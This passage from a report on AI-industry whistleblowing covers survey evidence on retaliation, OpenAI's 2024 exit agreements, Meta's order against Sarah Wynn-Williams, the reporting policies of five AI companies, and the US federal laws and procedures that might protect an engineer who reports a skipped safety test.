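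Surveys of current employees also miss many of the people who suffered most, so they tend to understate retaliation, whereas samples of famous cases overstate it. The Global Business Ethics Survey excluded anyone out of work, so an engineer who had been fired and had not yet found another job could not take part. *Whistling While They Work 2* partly avoided the problem by asking about previous organisations too, and 1,239 of its reporters described an earlier employer. But it still missed anyone whom retaliation had driven out of the workforce altogether, because respondents had to be working at one of the 46 organisations surveyed. Such surveys measure ostracism and bad reviews better than they measure dismissal.

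The evidence that retaliation is rising is weaker than the size of the surveys suggests. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Just released 2021 Global Business Ethics Survey report* (2021) announced that retaliation had more than tripled in the United States since 2013 and almost doubled worldwide since 2019. The 2023 edition says that the initiative changed its questions about retaliation in its last two updates, and it gives no global trend from before 2020. The initiative also expanded its global comparison from 10 countries to 42, which matters because rates differ widely between countries. PR Newswire's *Global Workplace Survey* reports that an older edition found rates of 29% in China and 74% in India. In Australia, IBAC's *Organisational culture key to wellbeing*, a newsletter article from Victoria's anti-corruption commission, reports that the share of public-sector whistleblowers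 who were mistreated had changed little in a decade.

### Common forms and possible predictors

Harassment was the most common form of retaliation in Beri and Baker's 30 cases, at 27–37%, followed by unjust dismissal at 20–30%. At least four people, or 13%, received death threats. Between 43% and 57% suffered damage to their careers. These proportions come from famous cases, so they probably overstate how often the more dramatic forms occur. *Whistling While They Work 2* drew attention to informal harms, such as stress and isolation, among ordinary employees.

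Comparing workers who report outside the company with those who report only inside it will not show whether going outside leads to more retaliation, because many external reporters first reported internally. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the whistleblowers made their first report to an outsider, but at least 83% made their last one to an outsider. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative cites its own earlier finding that the first acts of retaliation occur within three weeks of a report and that more usually follow over the next year or longer. Some workers may therefore go to a regulator because their managers have already punished them. These workers would raise the retaliation rate among external reporters even if going outside had done them no further harm.

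Judgments about how serious the wrongdoing was have a similar problem. An employer has more to lose from a report that its product is lethal than from one about padded expenses, so it has a stronger motive to silence the reporter. But a worker who lost her job over a report may remember the wrongdoing as more serious than she would have if she had kept it. To separate these effects, researchers would need a rating of the wrongdoing made before the employer responded.

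The evidence that supportive management protects reporters has partly the same problem. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative recommends building a stronger ethical culture, and it measures culture partly by whether employees trust their managers to keep promises. Employees who have suffered retaliation will presumably say they don't, so the questions themselves would create some of the correlation between weak culture and retaliation. IBAC's article reports that the Australian research found both culture and risk assessments important to whistleblowers' wellbeing. An assessment made when a report arrives would usually come before any harm, so its link with better outcomes is more informative. However, organisations careful enough to assess the risk may also have kinder managers, which could explain some of that link.

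Griffith University's *Most deserving whistleblowers get no protection new research shows* (2021) describes an analysis of more than 1,300 cases in 33 organisations. More than half of the public-interest whistleblowers who experienced serious repercussions received no remedy, even though their employers had long been subject to whistleblower laws. All but four of the organisations were public bodies, so the finding is a poor guide to private technology companies.

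### Software engineers and AI workers

The most widely quoted figure for technology workers comes from a small British poll. Engprax's *75% of software engineers faced retaliation last time they report wrongdoing* (2023) reports a survey by the polling company Survation of 280 software engineers on a single day in October 2023. Of these, 53% said they had suspected wrongdoing at work, and three-quarters of those who reported it said they faced retaliation the last time they did so. Engprax, which sells software audits and investigations, extrapolated this to about 145,000 engineers across the United Kingdom.

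According to Computer Weekly, the 75% figure is based on 116 people who had reported wrongdoing, about 87 of whom said they had suffered retaliation. Even if the 116 were a random sample of engineers who report wrongdoing, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. The poll's definition of retaliation matters more, because it included being "treated differently" as well as being fired, denied a promotion or pay rise, harassed or bullied. Being treated differently could mean anything from exclusion from a project to minor social awkwardness.

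Among engineers who had not reported, 59% cited fear of retaliation by management, the most common reason, and 44% cited fear of retaliation by colleagues. If this group included only those who had suspected wrongdoing but were not among the 116, it contained about 30 people. ITPro's *Workplace retaliation is stopping software engineers from speaking out over malpractice* adds that 16% of engineers said their organisation had no dedicated reporting policy or procedure. The poll is decent evidence that many British engineers feel unsafe reporting wrongdoing, but not that exactly three in four suffer retaliation.

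No representative survey of workers at AI companies appears to exist. The closest attempt is an anonymous online questionnaire that AIWI developed with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels workers can use. AIWI promised a report but does not appear to have published one yet.

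Its results would come from volunteers. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI plans to screen out impostors with trivia that only insiders would know and checks for inconsistent answers. Those precautions make honest answers more likely, but they can't show whether respondents resemble the workers who didn't take part. Workers with a grievance have more reason to spend 15 minutes on the questions, and the most frightened may not trust any survey. A representative sample would probably require the companies to supply staff lists, which might discourage workers from answering.

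AIWI has published some findings from earlier interviews with current and former employees and contractors at leading AI companies. AIWI's *AI Companies*, part of a campaign for companies to publish their reporting policies, says that a large share of these insiders did not know of or understand their employer's internal reporting system. AIWI's research also suggests that some AI employees suspect a report would achieve nothing or be a trap. One respondent to an anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or give any percentages, so its evidence shows that such distrust exists but not how common it is.

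It is even less clear whether AI workers know which regulator to call. In Outten & Golden's poll, 44% of American workers said they were unaware of government whistleblower programmes such as the Securities and Exchange Commission's. AI workers may be better informed, but an engineer could know that the commission takes tips and still not know where to report a dangerous model.

Surveying companies would not show what their workers know. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) asked AI companies whether their policies protect people who report in good faith. A company can truthfully answer yes even if its engineers are afraid to look up the policy. One former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if a worker had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing.

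## Confidentiality agreements, equity terms and company reporting policies

A worker who knows where to report a danger may still have signed a contract that appears to forbid it. Technology companies typically ask staff to sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and some ask for more promises when they leave. The same companies also write policies inviting staff to raise concerns.

### How contracts keep workers quiet

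A confidentiality agreement bars a worker from disclosing the company's non-public information. At an AI company, that can cover almost everything a useful safety report would contain, such as test results, training methods and descriptions of unreleased models. If she breaks the agreement, the company can ask a court to order her to stop and pay damages. The law creates some exceptions, but a worker who can't find them in the agreement may assume there are none.

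A non-disparagement clause bans criticism even when the critic reveals nothing secret. A former engineer bound only by a confidentiality agreement could still call her old employer reckless on the basis of its public statements, but a non-disparagement clause would typically forbid that, even if she was right. Companies usually ask for such a clause when a worker leaves and offer severance pay in return.

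Some companies also reserve a right to cancel vested equity, which a worker has already earned, or to control when she can sell it. Shares in a private company don't trade on an exchange, so a former employee often has to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges with outside investors. If the company excludes her from those sales, she still owns the shares but often can't sell them.

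A company with these powers could silence many workers without ever cancelling anyone's shares. Suppose a worker holds $2 million in vested equity and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing it if she speaks out. Speaking out then has an expected cost of $200,000, before legal fees.

An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge and jury, and courts overturn the result only on narrow grounds. The hearing is private and the documents usually stay confidential, so even a worker who wins may leave no record that would help a colleague with the same manager. Congress has excluded some claims from arbitration agreements signed before the dispute, including retaliation claims under Sarbanes-Oxley, the corporate fraud law that Attaullah Baig used against Meta. Sayidali and colleagues note that the pending federal AI bills would do the same for AI whistleblowers'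 retaliation claims. Arbitration clauses do not bind regulators, who can investigate regardless of what the worker has signed.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper described the agreement OpenAI gave departing employees, in an article that the programmer Willison quoted on his blog. The agreement forbade former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that it existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Because of the secrecy term, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had no complaints or was bound by the agreement.

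In a separation letter, OpenAI gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested equity, which the company called units. Ordinary severance agreements offer workers something new in exchange for their silence, but OpenAI offered people what they had already earned. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

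Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign left him free to criticise OpenAI, but he had no assurance that he would keep his nearly $2 million.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded within days in a public statement, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published documents that made it harder to believe he had not known. Business Insider reports that in April 2023 Altman had signed incorporation papers for the holding company that managed employees' equity, and that those papers gave the company sweeping power over it. His signature does not prove that he knew, since people do sign long corporate documents without reading them closely.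 But Jason Kwon, another senior executive, had signed the separation letter with the 60-day deadline, which stated the condition in plain language, so other senior people at OpenAI knew of the practice even if Altman did not.

OpenAI reversed course the same month. In a memo, it promised former employees that it would not cancel any of their vested units, whether or not they had signed the agreements. It also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual. Kokotajlo kept his equity. No court had ruled on whether the agreements were valid, and the company changed them because of the publicity.

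On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve co-signatories published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism over risks and to stop punishing such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits. They also asked for a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, a request that AIWI quotes in its campaign for published policies. TechRepublic highlights their call for "a culture of open criticism". Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against workers who share confidential information about risks with the public after other routes have failed. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets until then.

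In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports that they alleged the agreements could have penalised workers for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them waive their right to whistleblower awards, which the SEC pays for useful tips. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* adds that the agreements appeared to require workers to get the company's permission before speaking to a regulator. OpenAI denied that it had ever tried to bar such disclosures. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long sponsored whistleblower laws, wrote to Altman asking for the company's current agreements to check that the terms had changed.

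The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint. OpenAI published its reporting policy that October and revised it in January 2026. In July 2024, Anthropic publicly gave up the non-disparagement clauses it had used in some severance agreements. In May 2025, Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

OpenAI's confidentiality agreements remain in force. When it announced the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) said that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures, which depends on what the law protects.

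### Rules that limit these contracts

SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with the commission's staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The commission can act over a contract's wording without showing that the wording silenced anybody. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form that threatened to discipline witnesses in internal investigations if they discussed the matter without permission, although the commission said it knew of no one the form had stopped from reporting to it.

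The rule also applies to private companies, because they sell securities to investors and often to their own staff. In September 2023, the private energy and technology company Monolith Resources paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made workers give up whistleblower awards. The agreements expressly allowed workers to report to the government, but the commission thought that removing the award discouraged them from doing so. The complaint against OpenAI made a very similar allegation ten months later. A penalty of that size would be minor for a leading AI company, but the commission has sometimes imposed much larger ones. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements with its clients.

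Rule 21F-17 protects only communications with the SEC about securities law. If a company skips a safety test and an engineer there believes it told investors the test had been done, she can report that to the SEC despite her confidentiality agreement. If nobody misled investors, the rule probably doesn't protect her. It also doesn't cover calls to reporters, and because the SEC enforces it, she depends on the agency deciding to act.

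The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives workers immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a court filing under seal, which keeps it out of the public record. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements or in a policy that the agreements refer to. An employer that doesn't can still sue the worker, but it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees under the act.

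The immunity does not cover disclosures to the press or excuse unlawful access to files, and it does not clearly block a claim for breach of contract. It also may not end a lawsuit early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had removed documents from its offices. He argued that he had given them only to his lawyer, to report wrongdoing. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because it did not yet have the evidence to decide whether the immunity applied. The engineer might therefore spend a year paying for her defence even if she eventually won.

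California's Silenced No More Act, which took effect in 2022, bars employers from using employment or separation agreements to stop workers from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, regardless of who receives the information. Its main examples are harassment and discrimination, but it covers any conduct the worker has reason to believe is unlawful. An employer that wants a non-disparagement clause must add a sentence preserving this right to disclose. Employers must also give departing workers at least five business days to consult a lawyer. Ifeoma Ozoma, who broke a non-disclosure agreement to accuse Pinterest of discrimination, campaigned for the act.

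Of the three rules, only California's could help the engineer if she went to a newspaper, but it may not cover her disclosure. A dangerous model may not be an unlawful act, and a court might doubt that a flaw in a product happened "in the workplace". The law also lets employers protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts in the workplace. If only the company's own safety policy required the test it skipped, she would struggle to use any of the three rules.

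### Meta's order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams, the former Facebook policy director who is now suing its parent company, Meta, signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left in 2017. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accused the company's leaders of misconduct. Meta went to an emergency arbitrator, who can issue temporary orders within days, before a full hearing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the arbitrator barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and that she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

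The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded Meta's defence that she had signed the agreement voluntarily and had to abide by it. This is a serious argument, because people do accept money for silence and companies would stop paying if courts didn't enforce these agreements. But a worker who signs on leaving cannot know which future events will make her experience important to the public, and the people who would have benefited from hearing about it were not party to the agreement.

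The arbitrator enforced a contract and did not decide whether the book was accurate. The order did not stop the publisher from selling the book, and Wynn-Williams testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025. She still could not discuss the book freely, and her lawyer said in 2026 that he could not promote it either.

California's act would probably not have helped her, because it applies only to agreements made from 2022 onwards. The Future of Life Institute notes that the National Labor Relations Board found some of Meta's broad confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses illegal. But the labour law the board enforces excludes managers and supervisors, so a former policy director would struggle to rely on that ruling.

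### What five companies promise

Of the five leading Western AI companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a full reporting policy by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence for its index. The other three had published only a code of conduct or a few general statements.

| Company | Public document | Concerns | Anonymous reports | Outside authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
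| OpenAI | Full policy, January 2026 | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Yes, with two-way contact | Free to report without telling the company |
| Anthropic | Full policy, March 2026 | Noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework | Yes, with two-way contact | Explains the right to report |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct only | Breaches of the code | Unclear from public documents | Described in a survey answer |
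| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy; main whistleblower policy not public | Breaches of the code; AI risk procedure in development | Planned for AI risks | Described in a survey answer |
| xAI | No policy | Unclear from public documents | Unclear from public documents | Says staff can report imminent threats to public safety |

xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI employees. The safety framework that xAI (2026) published on 30 June lists "employee escalation" among the ways it may learn of a serious incident. It does not explain how an employee would escalate anything, and it contains no promise against retaliation. In its earlier survey answers xAI did claim to forbid retaliation, so all five companies have made that promise somewhere.

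Former employees are the most likely to be excluded from the promise. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to the company, but it covers former employees only where European Union law requires this. A researcher like Kokotajlo would lose the policy's protection on the day he left, unless that law covered him.

OpenAI's policy covers any good-faith concern that a product could harm customers, third parties or society, even if the worker does not identify a broken law. The concern can involve weak safeguards, a flawed launch process or a failure to follow the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing dangerous capabilities. The policy would cover the invented engineer's concern about the skipped test even if no regulation required that test.

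The process that follows is weaker. OpenAI investigates alleged misconduct, but it says its review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. Compliance staff check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and they can refer the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. An engineer could persuade everyone that her facts were right and then learn that the appropriate executives had accepted the risk. A process like this is probably unavoidable, since a company can't let every employee who raises a concern veto a launch.

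OpenAI's policy defines retaliation broadly enough to include isolating someone, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which are the reasons employers usually give for a dismissal. If a manager dismisses an engineer after a bad review, the policy leaves the company to decide whether the review was honest. The policy also classes unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct, although its European appendix acknowledges that the law protects some disclosures to the press.

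The Future of Life Institute scored the companies' policies on 29 features and gave Anthropic an average of 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The differences among the top three mean little, partly because Google's score is based largely on survey answers that outsiders cannot check against a published policy. The institute also gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's Integrity Line lets staff report anonymously and lets compliance staff reply without learning who they are. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies, but AIWI had advised OpenAI on improving the earlier version and so was partly judging the results of its own suggestions.

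None of the five companies received any credit for monitoring retaliation against whistleblowers for a year after an investigation closes. OpenAI says it may check on some whistleblowers after 30 to 45 days. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's finding that retaliation often continues for a year or longer suggests that this period is too short. Meta's policies scored reasonably well, but the institute thought the company undermined them by enforcing its agreement with Wynn-Williams.

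### Who can enforce a company's promise

A company's promise not to retaliate adds the most protection where the law covers only reports of violations. If an AI company dismisses an engineer for warning about a lawful but dangerous model, it may have broken no rule except its own policy.

To enforce that policy in court, the engineer would generally have to rely on the implied-contract exception, which a disclaimer can defeat. Her employer might also be able to end the policy. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court allowed an employer to end a job-security policy that had no fixed term, provided that it had lasted a reasonable time and the employer gave reasonable notice. Her claim might also have to go to a private arbitrator. Transformer similarly criticized OpenAI's original policy for offering few specific guarantees to at-will staff who could lose valuable equity.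 AIWI asks companies to state clearly that their policies create rights that individuals can enforce, and to specify who has those rights.

A reporting policy that a worker can't enforce may still help her. If the company ignored its own procedure when it dismissed her, she can use that as evidence that its stated reason was false. A written assurance that staff may always go to a regulator would also make it awkward for the company to sue her for doing so. If the policy is published, journalists can compare it with the company's conduct, and it was journalists' reporting that got OpenAI to change its exit agreements.

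LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California law requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A company cannot withdraw that channel by editing its handbook.

Reporting internally can also expose workers to retaliation. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved workers who had first reported internally. About three-quarters of the SEC's successful whistleblowers also reported internally first, so a high figure is unsurprising and does not show that internal reports are more dangerous than external ones.

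## Federal law in the United States

No federal law protects every private-sector worker who reports a danger. Congress has instead passed separate statutes for particular subjects, often after a scandal or an accident. A 2012 law, for example, bars a carmaker from punishing an engineer who tells her managers or the Transportation Department about a defect in a car's software, even if the defect breaks no rule. An engineer who found a comparable flaw in a chatbot would have no equivalent protection, although a pending Senate bill, S. 1792, would create it for AI.

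The hypothetical engineer at the private AI company therefore has to show that her report about the skipped safety test falls under a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. Five statutes are the most likely to apply.

| Statute | Who is covered | What they can report | To whom | Deadline | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Employees of public companies, their consolidated subsidiaries and their contractors | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud; breaches of SEC rules; fraud against shareholders | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors, internal investigators | 180 days, to OSHA | Reinstatement, back pay, special damages, legal fees |
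| Dodd-Frank | Anyone who reported to the SEC in writing before the retaliation | Possible breaches of securities law | SEC | Six years from the retaliation or three from learning the key facts, ten at most, in federal court | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal fees |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 11(c) | Most private-sector employees | Hazards to workers | OSHA, the employer | 30 days, to OSHA | Reinstatement, back pay, other appropriate relief |
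| 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Employees of most civilian federal contractors and grant recipients | Contract abuses and violations; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, law enforcement, courts, internal investigators | Three years, to the agency's inspector general | Reinstatement, back pay, compensatory damages, legal fees |
| 10 U.S.C. 4701 | The same, for the Defense Department and NASA | The same | The same | Three years, to the department's or NASA's inspector general | The same |

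None of the five names the press as a recipient.

### The fraud laws

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting fraud brought down the energy company Enron. Section 806 protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a violation of an SEC rule. It covers internal reports, so an engineer who tells only her manager could qualify. However, it applies mainly to companies with publicly traded securities, so it may not protect her if her employer is private.

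In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of a public company's private contractors as well as the company's own employees. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that advised and managed the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds were public but had no employees, so if section 806 covered only a public company's employees, it would have protected nobody who did the funds' work. The dissenters objected that the ruling was so broad it could protect a babysitter whose employer worked for a public company.

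*Lawson* helps the engineer if her company provides services to a public company, as many AI companies do. But the majority did not decide how closely a contractor's alleged fraud must relate to its public client, and some lower courts have since read the ruling narrowly. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), a worker said that his private employer had overbilled its client, the drug company Merck. A federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed his claim because he had reported fraud against a public company, while the law was meant to stop fraud by public companies, alone or with their contractors' help. The engineer's claim would be stronger if the public client had told its shareholders that the model passed the test.

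She would also need to have reported something resembling fraud, such as a false statement to investors that the test took place. Attaullah Baig needed several versions of his complaint to connect WhatsApp's security to Meta's shareholders, even though Meta is a public company.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applies more easily to private employers, because securities law covers their shares too. It lets workers go straight to federal court and recover double their lost pay. A real estate company fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations but before he told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. That definition overrode an SEC rule that had also protected internal reports.

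The ruling gives a worker a reason to go to the SEC before her company has had a chance to fix the problem. This is awkward for companies as well as workers, since most companies would rather hear about a problem first. The court reasoned that Congress wanted people to tell the SEC and wrote the definition of "whistleblower" accordingly. Under the SEC's current rules, a worker must send her information in writing before the company retaliates. If she tells her manager on Monday, loses her job on Wednesday and writes to the SEC on Friday, Dodd-Frank does not protect her against that dismissal. Robert Gruendel, who says that Figure AI may have misled its investors, would have the same problem if he made only internal reports before his dismissal.

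Dodd-Frank also lacks Sarbanes-Oxley's exemption from arbitration agreements, and federal appeals courts have sent retaliation claims under it to private arbitrators.

### Workplace safety

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act covers the engineer's private employer and does not require the complaint to involve fraud. But it protects complaints about hazards to workers, and the engineer is worried about what a model will do to the public. Gruendel's warnings about fractured skulls would fit this law much better than a warning about a chatbot, because a robot with a faulty safety system could injure the people testing it.

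A worker whose complaint falls under section 11(c) has only 30 days to file it, and she cannot sue under that section herself. If OSHA finds that her employer retaliated, the Labor Department decides whether to take the employer to court.

### Danger and federal contracts

The contractor statutes are the engineer's best chance of protection if her employer holds a federal contract. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) lists what contractors' employees can report under both statutes: gross mismanagement of a contract or grant, gross waste of federal funds, abuse of authority, violations of law related to a contract or grant, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

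An AI company might argue that the danger must also be connected to the contract. Suppose the engineer's company sells a chatbot to the Department of Agriculture, but the skipped test was for a different model that only consumers use. Her lawyer would respond that Congress required a connection to a contract or grant for mismanagement, abuse of authority and legal violations, but not for danger. Courts usually treat such differences as deliberate. The defence statute also lists danger in a separate paragraph.

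The company's lawyer would answer that these are contracting laws, and that their procedures assume the reported danger is connected to a contract. For example, a worker complains to the inspector general of the agency "involved", and it is unclear which agency that is when the danger is unrelated to any contract. The lawyer would add that if no connection were required, one small sale to the government would give every employee of a large company protection for reports about any of its products. These are reasonable points about what Congress may have intended, but the wording favours the engineer. If she can show that a federal agency uses the model or plans to, she may be able to avoid the argument altogether.

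She would still have to show that she reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears many federal employees' cases, interpreted the same phrase in the case of Teresa Chambers, a police chief who warned that staff shortages endangered the public. The court considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. Under those factors, a report that a company skipped testing whether its model could help someone make pathogens, even though an earlier version had failed that test, might qualify. A report that the company releases models too quickly probably would not.

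The engineer must also choose the right recipient. An internal report counts if it goes to someone responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct, so a compliance officer is a safer choice than her manager. Outside the company, she could go to Congress, an inspector general or a law enforcement agency. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, is a riskier choice because it is not obviously a law enforcement agency and may have no role in overseeing her employer's contract.

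The statutes do not apply to elements of the intelligence community, such as the National Security Agency. That exclusion could matter to workers who deploy AI models for those agencies, since secrecy already limits whom they can tell about safety concerns.

Reporting to Congress may also have become more complicated. On 20 November 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14438, which requires contractors to notify the White House and their contracting agencies immediately of congressional requests about their communications or work with the executive branch. Contractors that do not comply could lose their contracts. National Law Review explains that the order does not change the whistleblower statutes or mention employees. But if the engineer tells a congressional committee about the test and the committee then asks her employer for records of its federal work, the employer might have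 to report that request to the officials who award its contracts. This would give the employer another reason to find out who spoke to the committee.

### The contractor bill in Congress

Congress came close to strengthening both contractor statutes in 2026. The Senate passed the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, S. 4631, by unanimous consent on 21 May (Congressional Record, 2026). The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, by voice vote on 20 July (House Oversight Democrats, *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* notes that the two versions differed and that the House bill left out intelligence contractors.

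On 30 November, the House debated the Senate's bill. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports that Representative Grothman of Wisconsin, who presented the bill, said a federal inspector general had found that a lack of protections discouraged contractors from coming forward. The bill won a voice vote, but Grothman then objected that too few members were present, which postponed the final decision. The House passed the bill with an amendment on 2 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Senate Clears Epstein II Without a Vote* (2026), so the bill had to return to the Senate.

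The Senate has little time to agree to the amendment. National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026) describes the current three-week work period as the last of this Congress. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) would give danger a separate clause in the civilian statute too, although the December amendment may differ. A separate clause would strengthen the argument that no link to a contract is necessary. The July text would also protect workers who refuse an order to break a law related to a contract. It would cover contractors themselves as well as their employees, which could help an independent safety tester whom the government hires directly.

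The July text would protect former employees only if they reported before they left, so it would still not protect a researcher who resigned and then warned an inspector general.

Two other changes would close gaps that employers can use now. In *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent a contractor employee's claim to arbitration because the civilian statute barred waivers of workers' rights without mentioning arbitration. Under the July text, no arbitration agreement signed before a dispute could waive those rights. Current law also forbids a reprisal requested by a federal official, unless the request is a binding order within the official's authority. The bill would remove that exception by declaring that no official has authority to request a reprisal, and it would let agency heads propose discipline for officials who request one.

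### From complaint to court

If the engineer works for a contractor to a public company, and it tells her on 1 March 2027 that it is dismissing her, she has until 28 August to file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint with OSHA. The filing period starts when she learns of the decision, even if her last day at work is weeks later. She can complain by telephone, by letter or online, and she doesn't need a lawyer or a special form. If she also wants to file under section 11(c), she has only until 31 March.

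OSHA first checks whether her account, if true, could amount to retaliation. If it could, the agency notifies the company, which has 20 days to respond in writing. An investigator then collects documents and interviews witnesses. The law gives OSHA 60 days to reach a finding, although investigations often take much longer. Even an investigation that finished on time could use up the whole grace period on her H-1B visa.

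If OSHA finds that a worker's complaint is well founded (a "merit finding"), it can order the company to give her job back while the case continues. The company's objection does not suspend this order, called preliminary reinstatement. In principle, it is the most useful remedy for someone who would otherwise lose her income, visa and unvested shares before the case ends, but the company might not obey it. In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to enforce such an order. One of the three judges thought courts had no power to enforce preliminary orders under Sarbanes-Oxley, another thought the Labor Department had not given the employer a fair enough process, and the third would have enforced the order.

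Either side can object to OSHA's findings within 30 days and ask for a hearing before a Labor Department administrative law judge. The judge considers the case afresh, so OSHA's findings give neither the engineer nor her employer an advantage at the hearing. Both sides can demand documents. The losing side then has 14 days to ask the department's Administrative Review Board to review the decision, and whoever loses there can go to a federal court of appeals.

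A worker can take her claim to a federal district court and ask for a jury if the Department of Labor has not issued a final decision within 180 days of her complaint and she did not cause the delay. If she files on 1 May, she can do this from late October. Baig used this route against Meta.

For a contractor claim, the engineer instead complains to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency then has 30 days to order or refuse a remedy. If the agency refuses or does nothing for 210 days, she can sue.

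### The burden of proof

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a worker must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the employer's decision. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report. This burden of proof comes from AIR21, a 2000 law that protects aviation workers (49 U.S.C. 42121(b)). The contractor statutes use essentially the same rule, which comes from the law on federal employees.

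Suppose the engineer had excellent reviews until she reported the skipped test to the compliance office. Three weeks later, her manager wrote that she "blocks launches", and ten days after that the company dismissed her along with 39 other people. The timing and the manager's comment could persuade a judge that the report contributed to her dismissal. Even if the company had a good reason to cut 40 jobs, it may still have chosen her because of her report.

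The company must then show that it would have put her on the list even if she had not made the report, not just that it could have. A draft list from before her report with her name on it would be strong evidence. If the draft came after the report, the company would need other evidence of how it chose the 40, such as a ranking that it applied equally to engineers who had not complained.

The standard of proof can decide a close case. Clear and convincing evidence requires a probability well above 50%, though courts do not define it as a percentage. Suppose the judge finds that the report contributed to the engineer's dismissal, but also sees a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway. Under AIR21 she wins, because 60% is not clear and convincing. Under section 11(c), the Labor Department would lose on the same evidence, because it must show that she would have kept her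 job if she had not reported.

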